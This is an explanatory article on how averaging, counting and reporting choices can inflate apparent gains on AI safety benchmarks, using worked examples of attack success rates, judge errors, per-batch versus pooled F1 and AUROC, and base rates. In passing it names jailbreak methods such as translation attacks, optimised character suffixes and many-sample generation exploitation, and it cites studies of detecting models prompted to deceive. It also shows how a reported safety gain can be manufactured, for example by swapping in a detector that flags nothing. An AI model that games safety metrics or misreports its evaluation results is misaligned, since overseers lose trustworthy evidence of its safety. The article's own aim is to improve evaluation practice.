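# How the averaging and reporting of metrics can inflate gains on AI safety benchmarks

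## How a benchmark score is put together

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases for measuring how often an AI system does something harmful, or how well a safeguard catches it. The cases might be 200 requests for help with a crime. A language model answers them, a judge decides which answers are harmful, and the developer publishes a percentage. Developers and researchers cite these percentages as evidence that a new model is safer than the last one, or that a new defence works better than an old one. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found shortcomings ranging from technical to social.

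A model's percentage score on a benchmark depends on its behaviour and on how evaluators measure and report it. They decide how many answers to collect for each request, which answers count as harmful, how to average the results and whether to give a margin of error. Each decision can make a model appear to improve when its behaviour hasn't changed, or make a real improvement look larger than it is.

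Many safety benchmarks test refusal by presenting harmful requests and counting how often the model complies. Jailbreak tests also alter the requests in ways that tend to get around the model's safety training, such as translating them or adding a string of odd characters. Some refusal tests instead count how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Other benchmarks test a detector, a separate program that flags harmful prompts, harmful answers or lies. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal signals, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) covers deception detectors.

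Other tests check whether a model breaks rules or deceives people even when the user asks for nothing harmful. *AM-Bench* (2026) covers this kind of misconduct, which it calls agentic misalignment (an agent is a model that can act through software tools). In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for agents and found their metrics incompatible. They ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the four ranked the models alike.

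### From 1,000 answers to one number

A hypothetical safety test contains 200 harmful requests. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply on the next try. The testers therefore collect five answers to each request, 1,000 in all. A judge, which may be a person, a keyword search or another language model, marks each answer as harmful (1) or harmless (0). The testers repeat this procedure for an older and a newer model.

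*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) breaks any such evaluation into selecting the items, scoring each one and aggregating the scores. Aggregation is the rule that turns many item scores into one number, and it leaves a good deal of room. Say the judge marks 30 of the older model's answers harmful. They fall on 18 requests: ten requests drew one harmful answer, four drew two and four drew three. The newer model gives 20 harmful answers on 17 requests: fifteen drew one, one drew two and one drew three. The testers could report any of these results:

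| Counting rule | Older model | Newer model | Drop in percentage points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all 1,000 answers | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 33% |
| First answer to each request only | 3.0% (6 of 200) | 0.5% (1 of 200) | 2.5 | 83% |
| Request fails if any of five answers is harmful | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5 | 6% |
| Request fails if at least three of five are harmful | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.5 | 75% |

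Jailbreak researchers call this kind of figure an attack success rate (ASR). It is the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked, under a stated rule for counting attempts. With the any-of-five rule, the older model's ASR is 9%. The name is a little misleading because, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out, the rate is the share of goals that an attacker reached, and the attacker may have made many attacks on each goal.

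The number of attempts can greatly affect the score. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* for an attack that succeeds 1% of the time. Over 90 tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 60%, though each try still has only a 1% chance. Some tests avoid this effect by taking one answer per request. *RAS* (2026) does this with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, and reports the mean of the judge's 0 or 1 scores.

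A model's answers can vary with the seed, the number that fixes a computer's random choices. The five answers amount to five runs of the test, each with its own seed. Suppose the older model gave 6, 5, 8, 4 and 7 harmful answers in these runs, and the newer one gave 1, 5, 4, 6 and 4. Testers who used only the first seed would report that the rate of harmful answers fell from 3% to 0.5%, while testers who used only the fourth would report that it rose from 2% to 3%.

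The score also depends on whether the benchmark averages over all requests or over categories. The older model's 18 failures under the any-of-five rule might consist of 4 out of 20 requests about weapons and 14 out of 180 about fraud. The failure rate over all 200 requests is 9%, while the average of the two category rates, 20% and 7.8%, is 13.9%.

The mix of items has a similar effect. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 538 plain Chinese queries and 8,877 disguised versions. The models gave unsafe answers to 0.93–3.35% of the plain queries and 11.68–30.05% of the disguised ones. The overall rates, 11.06–28.43%, are close to the disguised figures because disguised queries make up 94% of the set. The same models would have looked far safer if 94% of the queries had been plain.

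### When the judge or the detector is wrong

Nguyen and colleagues used different judges to score the same kind of attack, which translates a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, then translates the answer back. A keyword search that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave the attack a 96.0% success rate. A language model that also graded how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one target model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

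When a judge gives grades, someone also has to choose the pass mark. HELM Safety, a public set of safety tests, averages the grades that two language models give on a five-point scale. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) counts an answer as a pass only if both models gave it full marks. The pass rate on HarmBench, the part of HELM Safety with 400 harmful requests, was 67% by that standard, and a lower pass mark could only have raised it.

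To measure how often a judge or a detector errs, testers compare its verdicts with trusted labels. The result is a confusion matrix. Here is one for an invented detector and 200 answers:

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| 100 harmless answers | 10 false positives (FP) | 90 true negatives (TN) |

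The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, TP/(TP + FN), which is 80% here. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, FP/(FP + TN), or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, TP/(TP + FP), which is 80 out of 90, or about 89%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), which is 160/190, or about 0.84.

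Recall uses only the harmful cases, and the false-positive rate uses only the harmless ones. Precision and F1 use both, so they change with the share of harmful cases in the test set even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. F1 is also a nonlinear function of the counts, so averaging it over small batches usually gives a different score from computing it on the whole test set.

Raw agreement with the labels can be misleading when one class is rare. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) ran a language-model judge on 54 outputs, 11 of which Reynolds had labelled as showing a safety risk. The judge agreed with 72.2% of the labels overall but with none of the 11 risk labels. A judge that always answered "no risk" would have agreed with 79.6%. This was a small pilot with one person's labels, but the same problem can occur in a sample of any size.

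Detectors usually produce a score, and the tester picks a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Tehabsim and colleagues set theirs so that 1% or 5% of a sample of harmless prompts would exceed it. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) explains that 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A detector in use still needs a threshold, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that a detector with a high AUROC sometimes had low recall for a particular family of attacks.

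A judge's errors feed straight into the score. For one answer per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate of harmful answers and TPR and FPR are the judge's true- and false-positive rates. Put in the 80% and 10% from the confusion matrix and a model with a true rate of 3%. The expected score is 0.8 × 3% + 0.1 × 97%, or 12.1%, and about four fifths of the apparent failures are the judge's mistakes. The judge may also err more often on one model than on another. In an example from the same paper, two systems give harmful answers exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The expected scores are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two.

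### What the number is an estimate of

An estimand is the quantity testers want to know, and an estimate is the number they get for it from their data. For a 0-or-1 score, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) writes the estimand as γ, the expected score over all the inputs that could have been sampled, and the estimate as γ̂, the average score over the N sampled inputs.

"All the inputs that might have come up" needs a careful definition. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all items similar to those in it. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. In the invented test,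 benchmark accuracy covers only the 200 requests, while generalized accuracy covers all requests like them.

*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) treats the aggregation rule as part of the estimand, the quantity being estimated, along with the metric, the population and how the data are obtained. The any-of-five and three-of-five rules therefore measure different things, and neither result corrects the other. The first-answer rule and the share of all 1,000 answers have the same estimand. Their results for the newer model, 0.5% and 2.0%, differ by chance, and the 2.0% is more reliable because it comes from a larger sample.

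Chouldechova and colleagues liken mismatched estimands to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be unfair no matter how many patients took part.

More data reduces the error due to chance. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from its estimand by chance. For a share s of n independent cases, it's √(s(1 − s)/n), so 6 harmful answers in 200 give 3% with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. An error bar showing the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, here from about 0.6% to 5.4%.

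Computing the error bar also involves a choice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises averaging the answers to each question before computing the standard error, because five answers to one question aren't five independent pieces of evidence. For the older model's 1,000 answers, this gives a standard error of 0.8 points. Treating all 1,000 as independent gives 0.5, which makes the result look more precise than it is. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

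### How a gain gets bigger on paper

A fall from 6 harmful answers in 200 to 1 in 200 is a drop of 2.5 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 83%. A fall from 60% to 10% is also an 83% reduction, but it is a drop of 50 points. Small counts also make the relative figure unstable. In the first example, two more harmful answers from the newer model would cut the reduction to 50%. Readers need both counts to interpret a claim of "83% fewer harmful answers".

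That is a matter of wording. A gain can also come from the measurement itself, in three ways.

Some rules raise every score. Allowing ninety tries instead of one will raise the success rate of almost any attack, and a lenient judge will make any model look better. If both sides of a comparison use the same rule, their order may stay the same, though the gap can widen or shrink. Comparisons across reports can mislead because the reports may use different rules. Suppose the developer in the invented example had published 9% for the older model under the any-of-five rule, and later published 0.5% for the newer one under the three-of-five rule. That would look like an improvement of 8.5 points, but using either rule for both models gives an improvement of at most 1.5 points.

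A rule can also favour the new method over its rival. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two jailbreaks. The new one, Generation Exploitation, sampled 8 answers under each of 49 settings of the target model and picked the most promising of the 392. The older one, GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, got a single answer. The reported success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The new attack may well be better, but we can't conclude that from these two rates.

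Chance variation can also be reported as an effect. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that one model's scores on two tests can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Picking out the most striking of several noisy results exaggerates the effect further. When Reynolds withheld the description of the expected behaviour from three language-model judges, the largest fall in agreement with the labels was 16.7 points. An analysis that pooled the three judges put the fall at 9.7 points, with an interval that included zero.

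This mismatch can arise without bad faith. Researchers who have built an attack that works by sampling many answers will naturally test it that way, and may run the older method the way its developers did. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave its computation out of the published code, which makes a mismatch hard for both researchers and readers to spot.

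## Calculation: averaging by batch versus scoring the whole test set

Evaluation software usually runs a test set through a model in batches, groups of items small enough to fit into the computer's memory. It can then score each batch separately and average the scores, which gives a per-batch metric, or combine the results from all the batches and compute one score, which gives a global, or pooled, metric. The two methods agree for some metrics, but for others they can differ by more than the improvement a developer hopes to report, even with the same model and test items.

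The same choice comes up whenever test items fall into groups, such as languages, sources or folds. Folds are the parts into which researchers split a data set for cross-validation. With ten folds, for example, they train a classifier on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat until every fold has been the test set. Much of the research on averaging concerns folds. Each fold is used to test a separately trained classifier, whereas all the batches in a safety test normally go through the same one.

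### Which metrics survive averaging

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, write the two summaries as

m̄ = (1/K) Σ m(Cₖ) and m_pool = m(Σ Cₖ),

where K is the number of folds or batches, Cₖ holds the four confusion-matrix counts for batch k, and m is the metric. The first formula scores and then averages, while the second adds up the counts and then scores.

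Accuracy, the share of items that a detector classifies correctly, survives averaging if each batch counts in proportion to its size. If batch k has nₖ of the N items, then

Σ (nₖ/N) × (correctₖ/nₖ) = Σ correctₖ / N,

which is the global accuracy. With equal batches a plain average gives the same result. In practice the last batch is often smaller. A test of 1,000 items in batches of 64 ends with a batch of 40, and a plain average gives each of those 40 items 1.6 times the weight of any other.

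Recall and the false-positive rate need different weights when averaged across batches. According to maldibatchkit's *Metrics Module*, the manual for a software package that scores classifiers batch by batch, average recall equals recall on the whole test set if each batch is weighted by its number of harmful items. The same is true of specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) if each batch is weighted by its number of harmless items.

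The pooled value is harder to recover for precision and F1 because their denominators depend on how many items the detector flags. Weighting each batch by its own denominator recovers it exactly, although the manual states that no weighting does. But these weights change from one detector to the next, and anyone who has them already has the counts needed to compute the pooled value directly.

Baygin and colleagues give an example with two folds, one of 10 items and one of 90:

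| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold of 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 90.0% | 66.7% |
| Fold of 90 | 36 | 9 | 9 | 36 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Plain average of the folds | | | | | 85.0% | 73.3% |
| Pooled counts | 37 | 9 | 10 | 44 | 81.0% | 79.6% |

Averaging by fold raises accuracy by 4 points and lowers F1 by 6.3, so it doesn't always inflate a detector's scores. The small fold holds a tenth of the items but gets half the weight in the average. Weighting the folds by size corrects the accuracy, since 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 80% is 81%. The same weighting gives an F1 of 78.7%, which is close to the F1 for the whole test set but not equal to it.

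A macro average is the plain average over classes or groups, and a micro average is the score computed from pooled counts. In another example from the same tutorial, a classifier sorts 100 items into classes of 50, 30 and 20 and gets 80 right. Micro F1 is 80.0%, the same as accuracy. Macro F1 is lower, at 75.7%, because the classifier finds only half of the smallest class, which counts as much as the largest.

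*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) reports both micro and macro F1 for a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in text for a model to read). The 12,111 test samples come from 16 public benchmarks, some of which contain only attacks or only harmless samples. Micro F1 pools all the samples, so the largest benchmarks dominate it. Macro F1 gives each benchmark equal weight but skips those with only one class, so a false alarm on an all-harmless benchmark lowers the micro score but doesn't affect the macro score. The micro score can also mislead, because most of the samples are attacks and a detector that flagged every sample would get 84.44%.

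### Batches with nothing to find

When harmful items are rare, many batches contain none. If the detector also flags nothing in such a batch, TP, FP and FN are all zero, and F1 is 0/0. The software then has to assign a value by convention, and the convention used can change which detector looks better.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items in 100 batches of 10. Twenty items are harmful, each in a different batch, so 80 batches have no harmful item.

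A detector that never flags anything misses all 20 harmful items, so its global F1 is 0. Its F1 is also 0 on each of the 20 batches with a harmful item, and it is undefined (0/0) on the other 80. If the software counts 0/0 as 1 because the detector made no mistakes on those batches, the average F1 across batches is 80/100, or 0.80.

A second detector catches 10 of the 20 harmful items. It also raises 40 false alarms, each in a different batch with no harmful item. Its global F1 is

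2 × 10 / (2 × 10 + 40 + 10) = 20/70 ≈ 0.286.

Scored batch by batch, it gets 1 on the 10 batches where it catches the harmful item and 0 on the 10 where it misses the item and the 40 with a false alarm. The score on the remaining 40 batches is 0/0, which is counted as 1. The average is (10 + 40)/100, or 0.50.

The detector that catches some harmful items has the higher global score, but the one that catches none has the higher per-batch score. A developer who replaced the former with the latter could report a rise in per-batch F1 from 0.50 to 0.80, even though the share of harmful items caught fell from half to zero. Only a check of published results can show how often gains have come about this way.

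Other conventions give other results:

| How the software computes F1 | Never flags | Catches 10, with 40 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Globally | 0 | 0.286 |
| Per batch, 0/0 counts as 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Per batch, 0/0 counts as 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Per batch, skipping 0/0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Per batch, skipping batches with no harmful item | 0 | 0.50 |
| Per batch, skipping batches where precision or recall is undefined | no score | 1.00 |

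Counting 0/0 as 0 ranks the detectors correctly again, but it counts as failures 40 batches that the second detector handled correctly. Skipping 0/0 leaves 60 batches for the second detector and 20 for the first, so the two averages no longer cover the same items. Skipping every batch with no harmful item keeps the same 20 batches for both detectors but drops all 40 false alarms from the score.

*Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (Forman and Scholz, 2010) describes the last convention in order to warn against it. Precision is undefined when a detector flags nothing, and recall is undefined when there is nothing to find. Dropping both kinds of batch leaves only the 10 batches in which the second detector succeeded, so it gets a perfect score.

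The average F1 also depends on batch size and the order of the items. With one item per batch and 0/0 counted as 1, each correct decision scores 1 and each error 0, so the average F1 equals the accuracy, which is 98% for the detector that never flags and 95% for the other. Averaging over batches doesn't change accuracy, but accuracy still ranks these two detectors the wrong way round. With a single batch of 1,000, the average is the global F1. If the test set is sorted so that the harmful items fill the first two batches of 10, the score of the detector that never flags rises from 0.80 to 0.98.

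The Python library scikit-learn lets the user choose how to treat 0/0. Its page for *sklearn.metrics.f1_score* lists a setting that counts 0/0 as 0 or 1, or excludes it from the average. The default is 0, with a warning. *Usage of metrics*, an old manual page for the neural network library Keras, described the library's precision and recall functions as computing only "a batch-wise average". Keras dropped both functions in version 2.

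### How large the bias gets when positives are rare

Forman and Scholz measured the effect with simulated classifiers whose true F1 they knew. Each simulated study had 1,000 cases in ten folds of 100, and between 1% and 25% of the cases were positive (in the class the classifier is meant to find). They drew the numbers of true and false positives at random for each fold, computed F1 by five methods, and repeated the procedure a million times.

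Only pooling the counts across folds gave a nearly unbiased F1 score. Averaging the folds' F1 scores, with undefined scores counted as 0, gave results that were too low. Skipping folds with undefined precision or recall gave results that were too high when positives were rare. Another method averaged precision and recall over the folds and then computed F1 from those averages. With undefined values counted as 0, its result was too low when positives were very rare and more than 1% too high when they made up 5% of the cases. The biases grew as positives became rarer and as the classifier got worse.

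A hand calculation shows the size of the effect in their hardest setting. With 1% positives spread evenly, each fold has one positive and 99 negatives. Suppose precision and recall are both 80%, so the true F1 is 0.80. The classifier misses the only positive in a fifth of the folds, and those folds score 0. The rest score 1, or less if there's a false alarm, so the average is about 0.75. The classifier flags nothing in about 16% of folds, and skipping those folds raises the average to about 0.90, a gain of 15 points with no change in the classifier.

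The bias persists even when no fold is empty, because F1 rises steeply when there are few true positives and flattens as their number grows. Losing one true positive in a small fold therefore lowers its F1 by more than gaining one raises it, so random variation between folds lowers the average. Computing F1 once from the pooled counts mostly avoids the steep part of the curve.

Forman and Scholz also tested a real text classifier on 1,504 documents, of which 15 were positive. It found 14 of them and raised 19 false alarms. Its F1 scores on the four folds were 100%, 89%, 38% and 50%, an average of 69%. Computing F1 from the average precision and recall gave 73%, and computing it from the pooled counts gave 58%. In a second task, the classifier flagged nothing in one of the four folds. The pooled F1 was 77%, the average over all four folds was 67%, and the average without that fold was 89%.

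These results support calculating F1 from pooled counts, and show that the direction of the error depends on how folds with an undefined F1 are scored. Scoring them as 0 penalises cautious classifiers that sometimes flag nothing, and the researchers argue that this has biased some of the literature towards methods with more false positives. Scoring them as 1 raises the average for a detector that flags nothing, as in the example with 100 batches.

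### A lower loss from a larger batch

Averaging by batch can also change a language model's measured loss, which is how badly the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). In the forum post *[Trainer] Evaluation loss changes with batch size*, a user of evaluation software from the company Hugging Face describes testing one model on the same 512 texts with different batch sizes. The loss was 2.414 with one text per batch, 2.340 with two and 2.299 with four. Larger batches made little further difference, with a loss of 2.296 at 16 texts per batch.

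The loss fell by almost 5% without any change to the model. The user traced this to a function that averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch. Averaging the batches gives every text equal weight when each batch contains one text, but when batches contain many texts, longer ones count for more within each batch because they have more tokens.

Suppose a text of 10 tokens has an average loss of 4 and a text of 90 tokens has an average loss of 2. If each text is its own batch, the average of the two batch losses is 3.0. If both are in one batch, averaging over all 100 tokens gives (40 + 180)/100, or 2.2. The fall in the user's figures fits this explanation if the model predicted longer texts better. When the user averaged within each text first and then over texts, the loss was the same at every batch size.

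This is one user's informal test, and loss is not a safety metric, but the same thing could happen to any safety score that averages over tokens. Two laboratories with different hardware might choose different batch sizes without thinking of them as part of the metric. Batch size does not affect the score if all the tokens are pooled or if the average is taken over all the texts. It can change the score when the batch averages are themselves averaged, because batches with different numbers of tokens then get equal weight.

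### The pairs that per-batch AUROC leaves out

A per-batch AUROC compares each harmful item only with the harmless items in the same batch. Suppose one batch has a harmful item scored 0.9 and a harmless one scored 0.8, and another has a harmful item scored 0.4 and a harmless one scored 0.3. The harmful item scores higher in each batch, so the per-batch AUROC is 1.0. Pooling the four items adds two pairs. The harmful item scores higher in one (0.9 against 0.3) but lower in the other (0.4 against 0.8), so the pooled AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

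In general,

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within batches) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across batches),

where w is the share of all pairs that fall within one batch, and the within-batch figure gives each pair equal weight. This share can be tiny. In the test set with 100 batches there are 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of a harmful and a harmless item, and only 20 × 9 = 180 of them, or 0.9%, share a batch. No weighting of the batch scores can recover the other 99.1%, because the software never made those comparisons.

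If the software assigns items to batches at random, the pairs it leaves out resemble the pairs it compares. The per-batch AUROC is then noisier than the pooled one but right on average. The two values differ systematically when the batches are unlike each other, for example because the test set is sorted by topic and the detector gives higher scores to everything about weapons.

The pooled AUROC is usually the relevant figure for a detector with a single threshold. In the four-item example, an operator who wants to catch the harmful item scored 0.4 must set the threshold so low that the harmless item scored 0.8 is flagged too, even though the per-batch AUROC is 1.0.

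Researchers who use cross-validation often recommend averaging instead, because each fold has its own classifier and the classifiers may use different scales. That reason doesn't apply to a single fixed detector. Forman and Scholz, who recommend averaging across folds, had four classifiers with AUROCs of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, an average of 92%. When they merged the scores into one list, the AUROC fell to 80%, mainly because a score of 0.5 didn't mean the same thing in every fold.

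Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found that pooling scores across ten folds could give an AUROC below 0.3 on random data, where it should be 0.5. If a fold happens to contain few positives, the other nine contain slightly more than their share, so a classifier trained on them tends to give higher scores. The fold with few positives therefore gets high scores, and folds with many get low ones. Averaging the fold AUROCs removes this bias because it never compares scores from different folds.

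The choice can also change the size of a reported gain. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that use motion data to judge whether a person has done an exercise correctly. It tested whether they do better with only the joints that matter for each exercise. The data covered ten people, and about 89–90% of the pairs used to calculate pooled AUROC compared two different people. With the selected joints, one type of classifier's pooled AUROC rose by 0.055, but its AUROC within each person rose by only 0.020. Another type gained 0.027 in pooled AUROC but lost 0.007 within each person.

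Some of that second change came from excluding cases. AUROC is undefined for a person who did an exercise only correctly or only incorrectly, so the within-person figure leaves those cases out. Dropping the same cases from the pooled figure cut the gain from 0.027 to 0.005. The study shows that a modest gain can depend on which pairs the metric compares. But with ten people, the uncertainty interval for each of these four gains included zero, so we can't conclude that either set of joints is better for these classifiers.

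### When pooling flatters a detector

Pooling can also inflate AUROC when some groups contain far more harmful cases than others. For example, a test set might contain ten answers to a prompt that tells a model to lie, nine of them deceptive, and ten answers to an ordinary prompt, one of them deceptive. A lie detector that only recognises the prompt scores the first ten answers 1 and the other ten 0. Its AUROC within each group is 0.5, because it can't tell lies from honest answers there. Pooled over both groups, its AUROC is 0.9.

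Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in an experiment reported in *Confidently Deceptive*. They gave language models five kinds of instruction. Two asked for a correct answer or simply for an answer, and three asked for a false one. The model also rated how likely each answer was to be true (its reported belief) and how firmly it could defend it (its commitment). Another language model read the answers and the reasoning behind them and marked which answers were deceptive. The researchers then checked whether the ratings could pick out the deceptive answers.

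One of their detection scores was low commitment. For Qwen3-32B on DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios in which models have some motive to deceive, its AUROC was 0.732 within the two conditions that didn't ask for falsehoods and 0.793 over all five conditions. Asad and colleagues explain that the pooled figure partly measures which prompt produced the answer, and that the two figures are not comparable.

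Their published deception rates show how much the prompt alone could contribute. The judge marked 47% of Qwen's answers as deceptive in each of the two conditions that didn't request falsehoods, and 90–98% in the other three. With equal numbers of answers from each condition, a score that only detected whether the prompt requested a falsehood would reach an AUROC of about 0.79, almost exactly the pooled result.

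On ThoughtCrime, a set of ethical dilemmas, the prompt almost completely predicts whether an answer will be labelled deceptive. The judge marked 98–100% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers as deceptive when the prompt asked for a falsehood, and none otherwise. Reported belief had a pooled AUROC of 0.992, but a detector that only recognised the prompt would also score about 0.99. Asad and colleagues could compute only a pooled figure for this benchmark because the ordinary prompts produced almost no deception.

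The comparison between 0.732 and 0.793 doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the pooled set includes answers to three more kinds of prompt. Pooling also didn't always raise the score. For Qwen on a third benchmark, MASK, the AUROC for reported belief fell from 0.864 to 0.797. At the other extreme, for GPT-OSS-20B on DeceptionBench, a score based on the gap between commitment and belief rose from 0.476, no better than guessing, to 0.903. A developer who quoted only the 0.903 would leave out that the detector had shown no ability to spot deception unless someone had asked the model to deceive.

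The remedy is to compute AUROC within each condition and then average, although this per-group method misleads in other cases. The right choice depends on whether comparisons across groups resemble decisions the detector will have to make. An operator who runs one threshold over all of a company's traffic needs those comparisons, but a researcher testing whether a detector can tell a lie from an honest answer to the same prompt should leave them out.

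### When the group is the unit of interest

Averages over groups also have a more general defence. Baygin and colleagues point out that a pooled score describes performance on a randomly chosen item, while an equal-weight average describes performance on a randomly chosen group. If one clinic contributes 900 of 1,000 scans, the pooled score mostly reflects performance at that clinic. Someone who plans to install the software in many clinics may reasonably want each to count equally.

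The manual for maldibatchkit, whose "batches" are the sites that supplied the data, recommends weighting sites equally when the goal is a model that works at every site. It also offers weights that give the smallest site the most influence, for cases where small sites are the hardest to serve. The manual says that weighting by size and weighting equally often lead to different choices of method, so it advises users to compare the two.

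The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose a detector catches 95% of 900 harmful prompts in English and 50% of 100 in Zulu. Its pooled recall is 90.5%, and its average over the two languages is 72.5%. The pooled figure estimates the share of harmful prompts the detector will catch if the mix of languages stays the same. The average gives more weight to the failure in Zulu, which attackers could exploit by switching languages.

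This defence applies to groups that mean something outside the test, such as languages, hospitals or types of attack, but not to batches of ten, a size chosen to fit a computer's memory. Readers have no reason to care how a detector performs on a typical batch, and a batch's contents may change if someone shuffles the file.

Choosing a larger unit can also raise a score for legitimate reasons. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) tested whether language models recognised passages from particular books, which would suggest that the books were in their training data. It averaged the results for all the paragraphs in each book and then computed AUROC over books, which appeared to give higher values than a direct calculation. Averaging many paragraphs cancels some of the noise, and a whole book is a sensible unit if the question is whether a developer used that book.

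Scoring by book leaves fewer cases, however. For GPT-4o Mini on publicly available text, the AUROC was 0.55 over books (interval 0.20 to 0.84) and 0.48 over paragraphs (interval 0.45 to 0.51). The apparent improvement of 0.07 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the book-level figure. The choice of calculation affected how strong the recognition looked, but the three models tested ranked in the same order under every variant.

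Even a well-chosen average can hide a group on which a model does badly. In a constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, a classifier is right 89%, 80% and 61% of the time at three medical centres with 200 examinations each. Because the centres are the same size, pooling the examinations and averaging the three accuracies both give 76.7%, and only the separate results show the low accuracy at the third centre.

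## Tests of detectors when harmful cases are rare

A balanced test set, with as many harmful cases as harmless ones, is convenient for measuring how often a detector errs on each kind. In real traffic, the share of harmful cases, called the base rate, is usually much lower and may be one in a hundred, one in a thousand or less. When the base rate is low, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if the detector did well on a balanced test.

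### How precision depends on the base rate

Call the base rate π. A share π × TPR of all cases are harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π) × FPR are harmless and flagged. Precision is the harmful part of the flagged total:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Suppose a detector flags 80% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones. On a balanced test of 2,000 cases, it catches 800 harmful ones and raises 50 false alarms, so its precision is 800/850, or 94%. In a set of 100,000 cases where one in 1,000 is harmful, the same detector catches 80 of the 100 harmful cases and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision falls to 80/5,075, or 1.6%, and its F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.03. Someone who checks the flags will read about 62 harmless cases for every harmful one.

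Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives a shorter version of the formula:

correct flags / false flags = (TPR / FPR) × π / (1 − π).

This detector has a true-positive rate (recall) of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a ratio of 16. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, the ratio would have to be 999 for half the flags to be correct. With recall still at 80%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08%. A rate that low is hard to measure, because a test with 500 harmless cases would produce only 0.4 false alarms on average.

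Changing the share of harmful cases in a test set can therefore produce a gain by itself. If a developer tests this detector on a set with 10% harmful cases one year and on a balanced set the next, its precision rises from 64% to 94%.

A balanced test, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, can also give a higher score to a detector that makes a bad tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms. Suppose a new version catches 90% of harmful cases, up from 80%, but flags 10% of harmless ones, up from 5%. On the balanced test, its accuracy rises from 87.5% to 90% and its F1 from 0.86 to 0.90. On 100,000 cases of which 100 are harmful, it catches 10 more harmful cases but raises 4,995 more false alarms, and its precision drops from 1.6% to 0.9%.

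Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, measured this kind of fall in a contest where eleven teams built image classifiers to spot early cancerous changes in the oesophagus. About 12% of the 26,408 test images were positive, meaning they showed such changes. The winning system had an AUROC of 0.920. With its threshold set to catch 90% of the positive images, its precision was 32%, meaning that 32% of the images it flagged were positive. The organisers then resampled the positive images to give 100 normal images for each one, which is closer to what doctors see in routine check-ups. The winner's precision fell to 3.5%, and no team reached 4%. A precision of 32% in the full set implies a false-positive rate of about 27%, from which the formula predicts a precision of 3.3% at 100 to 1, close to the measured 3.5%.

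### Accuracy and AUROC at low base rates

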